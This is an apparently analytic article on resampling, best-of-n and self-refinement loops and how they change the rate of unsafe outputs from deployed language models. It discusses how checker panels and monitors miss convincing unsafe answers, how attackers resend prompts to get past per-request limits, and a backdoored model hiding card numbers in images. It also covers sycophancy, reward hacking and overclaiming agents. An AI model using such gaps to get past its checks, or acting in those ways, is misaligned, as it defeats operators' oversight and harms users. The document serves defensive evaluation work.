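# Resampling and self-refinement loops in deployed AI systems: how they change the rate of unsafe outputs

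## What the loops are and where deployed systems use them

A language model is a program that continues a text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with other software around them. Some of that software determines which of the model's answers reaches the user. A resampling loop draws several answers to the same request and returns one of them. A self-refinement loop feeds an answer back to the model with an instruction to criticise and rewrite it. Developers usually use these loops to improve the quality of answers. For example, a model that solves a problem one time in five has about a 97% chance of solving it at least once in sixteen tries. But a loop also makes the user more or less likely to get an unsafe answer, such as working exploit code or another customer's password.

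### Why one prompt gives many answers

Language models write in tokens, each of them a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the sampling software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software picks one token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The constant $T$ is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible and their scores differ by 2. The software then picks the higher-scoring token 88% of the time at $T = 1$, 98% at $T = 0.5$ and 73% at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, this share approaches 100%. At any temperature above zero, two runs on the same prompt can diverge early, one opening with "Sure" and the other with "Sorry", and each run then continues from its own opening.

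A model's safety on a given prompt is a rate, and a tester can learn little about it from a single answer. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol gave a customer-service bot a password and told it to keep the password secret. They then sent the bot the same attack prompt 50 times, and it revealed the password in 11 of its replies. The bot ran on GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete, but current models also vary from run to run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the security firm Irregular in which Astra solved nine of ten simulated attack scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%.

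A candidate is one complete answer to a prompt, and the generator is the model that produces it. A checker is a model or program that accepts or rejects a candidate. A reward model is a learned model that gives each candidate a numerical score, so that software can rank them. Checkers and reward models are both stand-ins for the true criterion, which is what the operator means by safe or good. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, similarly separate a "proxy reward" from a "true reward". They attribute the gap between the two to scarce human-labelled data and the difficulty of turning a goal like safety into one number.

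A false acceptance occurs when a checker passes an unsafe candidate. The measure for judging a whole loop is its residual unsafe rate, the share of returned outputs that are unsafe by the true criterion.

### Four loops

The simplest loop is to redraw until a checker accepts:

1. Draw one candidate from the generator.
2. Show it to the checkers.
3. If enough of them approve, return it. Otherwise discard it and go back to step 1.

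Watts and Sokol use $n$ copies of one checker and require $k$ approvals. Copies of the same model can vote differently because they also sample at a temperature above zero. This loop can run forever, so a practical version needs a limit on draws. When it reaches the limit, it returns nothing or a fixed refusal, which is called abstention.

Best-of-n has no accept-or-reject step:

1. Draw $n$ candidates independently.
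2. Score each one with the reward model.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score.

This loop always returns an answer, so if all $n$ candidates are unsafe, the user gets the unsafe one with the best score. OpenAI was using best-of-n ranking by 2021, when WebGPT, a question-answering model with a web browser, returned the answer that its reward model ranked highest. A larger $n$ is not always better, because the winning score increasingly overstates the candidate's true quality (overoptimisation). A variant replaces the reward model with a majority vote, which suits maths problems, where many runs can arrive at the same final number. Free-text answers rarely match word for word. *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used a judge model to pick the final response in its safety tests.

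In a critique-and-revise loop the drafts come one after another. Yang and colleagues write it as

$$o_0 = p(q), \qquad o_i = p_{\text{reflect}}(q,\, o_{i-1}) \quad \text{for } i \ge 1$$

where $q$ is the user's question, $p$ is the model and $p_{\text{reflect}}$ is the same model under a prompt to reflect on the previous draft and improve it. The loop stops after a set number of rounds and returns the last draft. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, had a model criticise and revise its own answers against a list of written principles, in order to produce training data. Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues in 2023, ran a loop of this kind at the moment of answering, with no further training. Nothing in the basic version rejects a draft, and a revision can be less safe than the draft it replaces.

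The fourth loop is the agent loop, in which a model acts through tools. A coding agent writes a change, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits the code again, until the tests pass or its budget runs out. The test suite is the checker, and besides a pass or fail result it returns error messages that become part of the next prompt. An agent's attempts can also have side effects. A best-of-n loop that discards fifteen bad answers uses only extra computation, but if an agent deletes a file on its third attempt, the file remains deleted regardless of the final answer.

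### Why "more samples" has no fixed effect

Suppose that 2% of a model's answers to a prompt are unsafe, and a loop independently samples 16 answers. The chance that at least one is unsafe is $1 - 0.98^{16}$, or 27.6%, about fourteen times the chance for a single answer. But the user receives only one of the 16, so the user's chance of getting an unsafe answer depends on the rule that selects it.

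| How the loop picks one of the 16 | Chance that the returned answer is unsafe |
|---|---|
| At random | 2% |
| With a perfect selector | $0.02^{16}$, about $7 \times 10^{-28}$ |
| With a selector that prefers unsafe answers | 27.6% |

A perfect selector fails only if all 16 candidates are unsafe. Real selectors fall between that and the bottom row, where one unsafe candidate is enough for a failure. A reward model that scores a thorough answer above a refusal will match the bottom row on harmful requests, as will an attacker who can resend a prompt 16 times and keep the worst reply. OpenAI scores GPT-6 Astra against adaptive attackers by the same rule, so for a budget of $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all $n$.

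The tiny figure in the middle row assumes that every draw carries the same independent 2% risk, which operators should check before they rely on the figure. Resampling helps on prompts where the model's answers are sometimes safe and sometimes unsafe, and an average rate of 2% doesn't show how many prompts are like that. If 2% of prompts always produce an unsafe answer and the other 98% never do, all 16 draws are unsafe on those 2%, and the perfect selector still fails 2% of the time. If instead 4% of prompts produce an unsafe answer half the time, the average is again 2%, but the perfect selector fails on only about six prompts in ten million.

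None of these figures carries over to critique and revision or to agent loops, because there each attempt depends on the one before.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

Some commercial products use parallel sampling. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes the ChatGPT option gpt-5-thinking-pro as the ordinary gpt-5-thinking model with parallel test-time compute, which spends extra computation on several lines of work at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as GPT-5.5 in the same kind of setting. Neither description gives the number of samples or explains how the system turns them into one answer.

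The missing rule matters for safety because OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for those of Pro, and tests Pro separately only where it judges that the setting could materially affect the risk. Without the rule, outsiders can't tell whether the proxy is sound. It is sound if the selection doesn't depend on safety, as with the random pick in the table. But if the selector tends to pick fuller answers to borderline requests, Pro could be less safe than the model that OpenAI tested.

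Anthropic has described how it chooses among multiple samples, but only for research. In a 2025 post quoted in Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling*, the company said its researchers were sampling several independent thought processes and choosing among them by majority vote, by a second language model that checks the work, or by a learned scoring function.

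Both companies disclose more about their checkers. OpenAI runs a fast classifier on every conversation with GPT-6 Astra to flag biological, chemical and cybersecurity topics. A slower "safety reasoner" then reads the flagged exchanges and blocks high-risk responses. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that reads the model's internal activations during generation. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output while a separate check runs, then either blocks the answer or resumes it. In the terms above, this is a checker with abstention. OpenAI does not describe drawing a new response after a block.

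*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the same design, in which lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more compute. These classifiers judge a response together with the conversation that led to it, because attackers could exploit earlier versions that looked at outputs alone.

The closest thing to a redraw loop in these products is fallback to another model, which Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* describes in detail. Safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and several other models can decline a request before the answer starts or partway through it. A developer can have the API (the interface programs use to call the model) send the same request to up to three other models in turn, or to whichever model Anthropic recommends for that category of harm. If every model's classifiers decline,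 the last refusal stands. This amounts to redrawing until an answer is accepted, with a different model for each draw. A refusal that the model itself writes is separate, as Anthropic's billing guide points out, and doesn't trigger a retry.

Using a different model for the retry changes what the loop achieves. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, an Anthropic help page for users, explains that a flagged request goes to a less capable model. Offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 or 5.5 may go to Opus 4.8, and dual-use biology requests to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are not sent to a second model. The fallback limits the damage a false acceptance can do, because the weaker model is less able to provide harmful help. It does not necessarily make false acceptances rarer, although Opus 4.8 has its own safety systems.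 In Anthropic's earlier guide, which uses Claude Opus 4.1 as its example, the classifier ended the answer and the developer's application reset the conversation.

Streaming complicates any count of unsafe outputs because part of a rejected candidate can end up in the returned output. When a classifier stops a streamed answer midway, the text already sent stays valid, and the fallback model continues from it. Without streaming, Anthropic drops the partial text and the fallback model starts over.

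Two people using the same Claude model may also be using different systems, depending on whether a refusal triggers a switch to another model. In Anthropic's apps, the switch is automatic unless the user turns it off, and a notice shows which model answered. Anthropic also makes the fallback from its Fable models visible. On the API, there is no retry unless the developer configures one. Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets testers set the fallback models. A test of the API without a fallback measures a system that stops at the first refusal, whereas the app retries with another model by default.

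Anthropic doesn't publish its default routing for each model on the Models API, the service that lists what each model supports. Its pricing gives the only indication of its classifiers' error rates. Anthropic charges for refusals that arrive before any output when they concern biology, the development of competing AI models or the extraction of reasoning, because it says it measures few false positives in these categories. Cybersecurity refusals that arrive before any output are free, so the cyber classifiers presumably stop more legitimate work. The billing rules contain no figures and don't cover false acceptances, the most important number for a safety assessment.

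For coding agents, the disclosures cover monitoring more than the loop itself. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 checks its own work and keeps going until it is done, but doesn't give a limit on attempts. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended to customers a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and actions in Codex (its coding agent), ChatGPT and one of its two main APIs, and can pause or end a conversation. The monitor runs alongside the agent without holding up each action for approval, and OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before it intervenes. When an API request has no lasting conversation identifier, the monitor can raise an alert but can't automatically pause anything.

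Most published safety rates describe the generator alone. OpenAI estimated before release that about 0.056% of conversation turns with GPT-5.5 would potentially violate its harassment policy, but expected lower rates in production, where other safeguards operate. It also ran the main content-safety and jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra without those safeguards. This is a reasonable way to test the model itself, but the result corresponds only to the 2% in the worked example, without the other figures needed to calculate the deployed system's rate.

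Some tests cover the combined system. OpenAI reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio had designated for refusal, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of benign requests that the system allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. The remaining 17.1% of requests designated for refusal is not the rate of unsafe outputs, because answers that are not refusals can differ a good deal in risk, as SecureBio noted in its assessment of Sol.

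## Redrawing until the checkers approve

The simplest loop is also the easiest to analyse, because every draw starts afresh from the same prompt. Watts and Sokol described their version, Repeated Checking with Regeneration, in a 2024 preprint and published a revised paper in September 2026. Their formulas use a few dozen sample answers to predict the residual unsafe rate and the cost of a panel of checkers, which helps an operator decide how many checkers to run. The predictions depend heavily on how the checkers' errors are distributed, and the most convenient assumption about this distribution is wrong.

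### From approval rates to a failure rate

The panel releases a candidate if at least $k$ of its $n$ checkers approve. Suppose each checker approves a given candidate with probability $a$, independently of the others. The chance that the panel releases the candidate is then

$$P(a)=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}a^{i}(1-a)^{n-i}$$

Let $b$ be the share of candidates that are unsafe, $a_b$ the approval rate of unsafe candidates and $a_g$ the approval rate of good ones. These give the residual unsafe rate:

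$$\frac{b\,P(a_b)}{b\,P(a_b)+(1-b)\,P(a_g)}$$

The denominator is the chance that a single draw ends in a release. If it is 0.5, the loop needs two draws on average. Each draw costs one generation and $n$ checks, so if a check costs $c$ times as much as a generation, the average cost of a released answer is

$$\frac{1+nc}{b\,P(a_b)+(1-b)\,P(a_g)}$$

in multiples of the cost of one unchecked answer.

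The failure rate can fall exponentially as compute increases, because many votes magnify a small difference in approval rates. If the threshold $k/n$ stays between $a_b$ and $a_g$ while $n$ and $k$ increase together, each candidate's share of approvals settles near its own approval rate, so good candidates nearly always pass. The chance that an unsafe candidate passes shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each added checker, while compute grows only roughly in proportion to $n$. With the approval rates in the next example, a panel that requires 3 approvals out of 6 releases 8.0% of unsafe candidates. Requiring 6 out of 12 reduces this to 1.3%, and requiring 12 out of 24 reduces it to 0.04%.

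### The password test, recomputed

The example is the customer-service bot that gave away its password in 11 of 50 replies, so $b$ is 22%. Watts and Sokol ran 50 checks on each of the 50 replies. The checkers approved good replies 95.28% of the time and unsafe replies 18.4% of the time. A check cost 1.41 times as much as a reply, partly because a further model call had to turn each checker's reasoning into a yes or no. The formulas then give:

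| Approvals needed | Unsafe candidates released | Good candidates released | Residual unsafe rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 8.0% | 99.99% | 2.2% | 11.9 |
| 4 of 6 | 1.3% | 99.8% | 0.35% | 12.1 |
| 5 of 6 | 0.11% | 97.1% | 0.03% | 12.5 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.62% | 86.5% | 0.20% | 7.7 |

The 2026 paper has an error that matters to anyone who copies its settings. Watts and Sokol say they used six checkers, required four approvals and predicted a failure rate of 2.2%, but their formula gives 2.2% for three approvals and about 0.35% for four. The mismatch probably comes from the 2024 preprint, where $k$ was the number of *disapprovals* that triggers a redraw. With six checkers and $k=4$, a candidate with only three approvals would pass. The revised paper defines $k$ as the number of approvals but keeps the value 4.

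Their other experiment, on sycophancy (a model's tendency to give in to a user who is wrong), supports this reading. GPT-4o-mini first solved a quadratic equation, then a scripted user insisted on a different answer, and in 62 of 100 runs the model ended up with a wrong one. If release requires four approvals out of six, the formula predicts that the panel releases 31% of draws and that 3.7% of the released answers are wrong. If it requires three, the predictions are 43% and 15.4%. In the test, the panel released 1,000 of 2,405 draws (42%), and 15.6% of the released answers were wrong. So the published results almost certainly describe panels that needed three approvals.

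In the password test, Watts and Sokol ran the loop until it had released 1,000 replies, of which 32 (3.2%) were unsafe, with a 95% interval of 2.3% to 4.5%. They judge that the formula did reasonably well, but the panel missed a larger share of the unsafe replies than the formula had predicted. The generator produced 1,137 replies, and the panel rejected 137, only one of them wrongly. So 168 replies were unsafe, and the panel released 32 of those, or 19%, compared with the predicted 8%. The final failure rate was close to the prediction partly by luck, because only 14.8% of the replies in this run were unsafe, against 22% in the sample. With 14.8% as the input, the formula would have predicted a failure rate of 1.4%, less than half the observed rate.

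A single checker might have matched the six-checker panel's failure rate. With the approval rates from the sample and 14.8% unsafe replies, the formula for one checker and one vote gives a failure rate of 3.2%, the same as the panel's. A single checker would have cost about 2.9 times as much as an unchecked reply, while the panel cost 10.8 times as much. The panel's one clear advantage was that it rejected almost no good replies, whereas a single checker would have rejected about 5%.

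The loop cut failures substantially in both tests, from 62% to 15.6% in the sycophancy task. Each checker in that task saw only the problem and the final answer, so the user's insistence could not sway it. Operators can do the same whenever a checker can judge the answer without the conversation. Watts and Sokol point out that checkers can run one at a time and stop once the remaining votes can't change the result. In the password task, with three approvals out of six required, this lowers the expected compute from 11.9 to about 7.4 and leaves the failure rate unchanged.

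Both tests used old models and a single prompt each. Watts and Sokol call them a proof of concept and tell anyone with a high-stakes application to run their own tests.

### Some unsafe answers are convincing

Of the unsafe replies, 19% got through, rather than the predicted 8%, because the formula applies one approval rate, 18.4%, to every unsafe reply. Suppose instead that the checkers always approve two of the 11 unsafe replies in the sample and never approve the other nine. The average approval rate is still about 18%, but the two convincing replies pass any panel, so the residual unsafe rate stays at 4.9% however many checkers vote.

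Watts and Sokol know about this problem and offer a second estimator that corrects for it. It keeps a separate approval rate $a_j$ for each reply $j$ in the sample, computes that reply's own chance of release $P(a_j)$, and takes the unsafe share of the total:

$$\frac{\sum_j b_j\,P(a_j)}{\sum_j P(a_j)}$$

where $b_j$ is 1 if reply $j$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Convincing unsafe replies now count for more as the panel grows, as they do in the real loop. This per-answer estimator predicted 4.2% for the password test, inside the measured interval, while the pooled formula's 2.2% fell just below it. The two were closer in the sycophancy task, at 17.2% and 15.5%. This may be because checkers who see only a final number face few distinct candidates.

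The correction also makes the estimated cost of safety much higher. In the password task, under the pooled formula, each tenfold reduction in failures adds 3.5 times the cost of an unchecked reply, and a failure rate of one in a trillion costs 41 times as much as no checking. Under the per-answer estimator, these figures are 13.4 and 160.

The one-in-a-trillion figure is too unreliable to plan around, because it extrapolates from 11 unsafe replies. If one candidate in a thousand leaked the password in a way that the checkers didn't recognise, they would approve it as readily as a good reply, and the residual unsafe rate could never fall below roughly 0.13%, which is over a billion times the target. A sample of 50 candidates would miss this kind of reply about 95% of the time.

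Watts and Sokol's proof that failures fall exponentially excludes this case, because it requires the possible answer with the highest approval rate to be safe. They concede that nobody can guarantee this when the number of possible answers is astronomically large. Even where the condition holds, a convincing unsafe answer greatly increases the number of checkers needed. In a large panel that requires 95% approval, an unsafe answer with an 18.4% approval rate becomes ten times less likely to pass with every 1.6 checkers added. For an unsafe answer with a 90% approval rate, the same reduction takes about 138 more checkers.

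### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Copies of one model vote independently only in the sense that, once the candidate is fixed, one copy's random sampling doesn't affect another's. But all the copies share the same weights, so if one wrongly approves an answer, the next is likely to do the same. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) derives a similar guarantee for repeated judging and sends each query in a fresh context window to keep the calls independent. This stops one call from influencing another, but it doesn't prevent errors that the calls share because they use the same model.

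The method also needs checkers whose votes vary, and current models' votes vary little. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether agents had misreported incomplete work, repeating the judgement eight times on each of 774 runs with identical input. All eight verdicts agreed on 91.1% of the runs, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time, so seven extra votes from such a checker add little to the first. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) suggests starting with three to five votes, because voting removes a judge's random errors but not its consistent ones.

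More votes can make a loop worse. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact condition for majority voting when the loop can draw unlimited candidates. Extra votes lower the share of accepted answers that are correct if they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. Suppose half of all candidates are good and a single checker approves each of these 90% of the time. Of the bad candidates, 30% are convincing and win approval 80% of the time, and the rest never do. With one vote, 79% of accepted answers are good. A very large panel deciding by majority vote approves all the good candidates but also all the convincing bad ones, so the share drops to 77%. Iyengar found that real language-model judges met the condition on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers won approval from at least six of eight judges. The judges did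 not meet it on GPQA, a set of science questions.

An obvious remedy is to use checkers from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model had to pick the better of two answers, and the researchers measured how strongly the models' errors correlated. They convert the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between $n$ judges into an effective number of independent judges:

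$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset built for safety training, the correlation between the three models' errors was 0.60, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They were right 71% of the time on average. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach about 80% by majority vote, but these three reached 68%, which was worse than their average. On RewardBench, a general test of judges, they averaged 92% and reached 93% by majority vote, but their errors were almost as strongly correlated. Judges from different providers shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did with one another.

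*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports much the same for a larger panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task with 100 human labels per item. Together they gave about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, and the last four judges added only 0.2 of that. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if the judges' errors were independent. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

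Part of this overlap may come from the labels. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models each repeated 80 or 81 of the 84 errors that the researchers had selected from another judge. The paper suggests that the wording of the criterion may have pointed clearly to one answer, so every judge gave that answer even when the label differed. This would still be a problem for an operator, because checkers that all follow the written rule will all miss whatever the rule leaves out.

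Mixing strong and weak checkers helps somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six frontier judges, the effective number of judges on the safety data rose from 2.0 to 3.1, and majority-vote accuracy rose from 67% to 71%. On RewardBench, the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three frontier models from different companies. The judges in these experiments compared two answers, whereas a checker in a redraw loop accepts or rejects one, so the exact figures won't carry over. But the formula for $P(a)$ is clearly unreliable with the raw number of checkers. An operator can get a better estimate by labeling a sample of candidates, running the actual panel on them and counting how many unsafe ones it releases.

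### Consensus sampling

A model could cause harm that no checker can detect, for example by hiding a stolen card number in an ordinary-looking picture or planting a vulnerability that no reviewer can find. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a redraw loop that compares how likely several models are to produce an answer, without ever inspecting the answer's content. The principle is that an answer is suspicious if only one model would plausibly have written it.

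The operator has $m$ models, expects at least $s$ of them to be safe, and doesn't need to know which. The loop runs for at most $R$ rounds:

1. Pick one of the models at random and draw a candidate from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the $m$ models assigns to this candidate.
3. Accept the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all $m$.
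4. If no candidate has won acceptance after $R$ rounds, abstain.

Suppose two of three models are safe and produce a certain unsafe answer once in a thousand times, while the third is malicious and produces it half the time. The loop draws this answer with probability 0.167, the average across all three models. It accepts the answer with probability 0.001/0.167, or about 0.6%, where 0.001 is the average of the two smallest probabilities. The chance that any given round outputs the answer is the product of the two, 0.001, the same as if the loop drew only from the safe models.

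The same cancellation guarantees that the chance of returning an unsafe answer over $R$ rounds is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. This guarantee holds for every prompt and every definition of unsafe, and the operator doesn't have to specify the definition. It doesn't help if the supposedly safe models are unsafe on the same prompt. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to work better against backdoors, which an attacker would have to plant in several models, than against jailbreaks, since some jailbreak prompts work on many models.

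The drawback is that the loop abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$, where $R$ is the maximum number of rounds and $Z$ is the chance that a single round ends in acceptance. $Z$ is large when the models assign similar probabilities to the same answers. If two safe models out of three have an overlap of 0.2 (identical models have 1), $Z$ is at least 0.1, and the loop may need 44 rounds to get abstentions below 1%. The guarantee then allows up to 44 times the safe models' average risk, which is acceptable if that risk is one in a billion but useless if it is one in fifty. When $R$ is large, the algorithm does better than this bound, because the unsafe share of returned answers is at most $1/Z$ times the average risk, regardless of the number of rounds.

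For long free text, $Z$ can be close to zero. Two harmless models may prefer different punctuation, and these differences can multiply over thousands of tokens until neither model would plausibly have written the other's answer. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation. Overlap is more realistic for yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and short factual answers. The method also requires the probability each model assigns to another model's text, and an operator who rents models through an API may be unable to get it.

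Their image experiment tested consensus sampling under favourable conditions. Two sources generated images normally with Janus-Pro-7B, and a third used the same model to hide a card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return a tampered image a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. But the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly, and the tampered source was easy to detect because it assigned probability 1 to its own images. Independently trained models would be a much harder test.

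*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant, Reliable Consensus Sampling, that never abstains. If all $R$ rounds fail, it takes up to $s$ rejected candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities and returns the one to which the $m-s$ most favourable models assign the highest total probability. The proof assumes that a majority of the models are safe and that they overlap. The risk bound is the earlier one plus a new term, $(1-Z)^R$ times the chance that this last step picks an unsafe answer. The paper treats the new term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially with $R$. This holds if $Z$ is fixed and reasonably large, but if $Z$ is one in a million, a loop of 100 rounds still reaches the last step 99.99% of the time.

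The last step can also favour the attacker. In the image experiment, the tampered source assigns probability 1 to its own image, so that image wins the final comparison whenever it reaches that step. Working through the published algorithm for this case shows that it returns a tampered image on about 22% of requests with two rounds and about 4% with four. Consensus sampling would have returned nothing on those requests. The paper reports better safety than consensus sampling in its own experiments, which include unsafe models that collude by assigning low probabilities to safe answers. But an operator who switches off abstention relies on assumptions about the attacker that the original guarantee does not need.

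### What to do when the budget runs out

Iyengar's formula for capped loops shows that, on a single prompt, stopping after $N$ draws does not change the unsafe share of the answers that the loop returns, whatever the value of $N$. If each draw has a chance $r$ of release, the loop abstains with probability $(1-r)^N$. The unsafe share is also unchanged if the loop draws all $N$ candidates at once and returns a random one of those accepted, but not if it ranks them by reward.

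The limit matters a great deal across different prompts. Suppose a checker approves 95% of safe candidates and 5% of unsafe ones. Suppose also that 2% of the generator's answers are unsafe on an ordinary prompt, rising to 98% on a successful attack prompt.

| Limit on draws | Ordinary prompt: no answer | Ordinary prompt: unsafe answer | Attack prompt: no answer | Attack prompt: unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
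| 1 | 6.8% | 0.10% | 93.2% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.11% | 81.0% | 13.7% |
| 10 | about 0% | 0.11% | 49.4% | 36.4% |
| None | 0% | 0.11% | 0% | 72.1% |

Two or three draws remove nearly all the needless refusals on ordinary prompts. Almost all further draws are for prompts on which the generator rarely produces a safe output, and on those prompts the loop mostly continues until the checker approves an unsafe output by mistake.

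Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in code. They drew 200 solutions to each problem in a standard programming benchmark, accepted the first that passed the benchmark's tests, and judged its correctness with a more thorough set of hidden tests. A correct solution earned 1 point, a faulty one that passed lost up to 8, and returning no solution scored 0. Problems that needed more attempts tended to be harder, and more of their accepted solutions were faulty. The best limit on draws was often five or fewer, even with no penalty for computation. When a faulty solution lost more points than a correct one earned, the best limit for some weak models was zero. The models were of the GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 generation. A stronger generator fails on fewer problems, which changes the best limit, but an imperfect checker still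 restricts what redrawing can achieve.

When the system reaches the redraw limit, the safest default is to return a refusal that the operator wrote in advance. Returning the last candidate, or the one with the most votes, would release something the panel has just rejected. A retry on a different model, as in Anthropic's fallback, is another draw and should count toward the same limit. For important requests, a person can review the rejected candidates.

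The checkers also have to accept refusals by the generator. On an attack prompt, a refusal may be the only safe candidate the model produces, and if the panel rejects it as unhelpful, the loop will redraw until the model complies. Watts and Sokol's checker prompt for the password task guards against this with a worked example in which a refusal counts as acceptable.

Attackers can also easily get around a per-request limit by repeating the request. With one draw per request, the attack prompt in the table succeeds 4.9% of the time, but an attacker who sends it 20 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. Kalai and colleagues warn that their guarantee also applies to one prompt at a time and weakens with repeated calls. For the budget to constrain attackers, an operator has to count draws per user or account and treat a run of exhausted budgets as a warning sign.

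## Best-of-n: what picking the top-scored answer does as n grows

Unlike the draw limit in a redraw loop, the number of draws in best-of-n changes the unsafe share of answers returned for a given prompt, because the reward model's top pick from a larger set tends to have a higher score. Whether this makes the output safer depends on which answers the reward model ranks highest, and an operator can find that out only by judging some of those answers against the true criterion.

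### Where the winner sits in the ranking

Give every answer that the model could produce to a prompt a quantile $u$, the share of the model's answers that score below it. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner of $n$ independent draws falls below $u$ only if all $n$ candidates do, which has probability $u^n$. The winner's quantile therefore has the density

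$$p_n(u) = n\,u^{n-1}$$

and its mean is $n/(n+1)$. The winner of 16 draws outscores 94% of the model's answers on average, and the winner of 256 outscores 99.6%. These figures hold for any reward model that gives no two answers the same score, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores.

The density never exceeds $n$, so best-of-n can make any kind of answer at most $n$ times as common as it is in single draws. A more usual measure of how far selection moves the output from the original model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the ratio between an answer's probability under the loop and its probability under the original model, and averages the logarithm of this ratio over the answers that the loop returns. For best-of-n it is at most

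$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

with equality when no scores tie. This gives 1.84 nats (units of natural logarithm) at $n = 16$ and 4.55 at $n = 256$. Because the divergence grows so slowly, best-of-n can seem to stay close to the original model, but for rare kinds of answer it doesn't. Answers from the top-scored 1% make up 1% of single draws, 15% of the winners at $n = 16$ and 92% at $n = 256$.

### The same unsafe rate, two opposite outcomes

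Suppose that 1% of a model's answers to a prompt are unsafe, but 5% of the top-scored 1% are. This could happen if the reward model favours thorough answers and the most thorough ones include a dangerous detail. Suppose also that the other unsafe answers are spread evenly over the lower 99% of the ranking. Now compare a second reward model, for which only 0.1% of the top-scored 1% are unsafe. The winner comes from the top 1% with probability $1 - 0.99^n$, which gives these rates:

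| Candidates ($n$) | Winner comes from the top 1% | Unsafe rate if 5% of the top is unsafe | Unsafe rate if 0.1% of the top is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 1.1% | 0.97% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 1.6% | 0.87% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 2.9% | 0.58% |
| 256 | 92.4% | 4.7% | 0.17% |

At $n = 4$, a tester would need tens of thousands of labelled outputs to tell the two systems apart, but at $n = 256$ one produces unsafe outputs 28 times as often as the other.

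The unsafe rate can also change direction as $n$ grows. Suppose that 2% of answers in the lower half of the ranking are unsafe, 0.2% of those between the middle and the top 1%, and 5% of those in the top 1%. The unsafe rate is 1.15% at $n = 1$, because a single draw often lands in the lower half. It falls to 0.49% at $n = 5$, then climbs to 0.91% at $n = 16$ and 4.6% at $n = 256$. An operator who tested only up to five candidates would conclude that drawing more makes the system safer. A safety test of best-of-n therefore has to use the same $n$ as the deployed system.

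### Overoptimisation and the hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues explain the danger through the winner's curse, a term from auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bidder is likely to be one who overestimated it. Similarly, the highest-scored candidate in best-of-n is likely to be one the reward model overrated.

The top-scored answer can be overrated and still get better as n grows. Suppose that true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. On average, half of the top answer's lead in score is then real and half is error. The score exaggerates the improvement, but true quality still rises with every extra candidate. True quality falls only if the answers at the very top of the ranking are worse than those a little below, which happens when the reward model makes its largest mistakes on the answers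 it scores highest.

Khalaf and colleagues give a simple example of this. The true reward of an answer at quantile $u$ of the score is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, so it rises until about the 92nd percentile and then drops to zero at the top. Scaled to a maximum of 1, the average true reward is 0.19 for a single draw and peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13 candidates. By $n = 256$ it has fallen to 0.12, below the single-draw average, even though the score keeps rising. They call the value of $n$ at the peak the hacking threshold.

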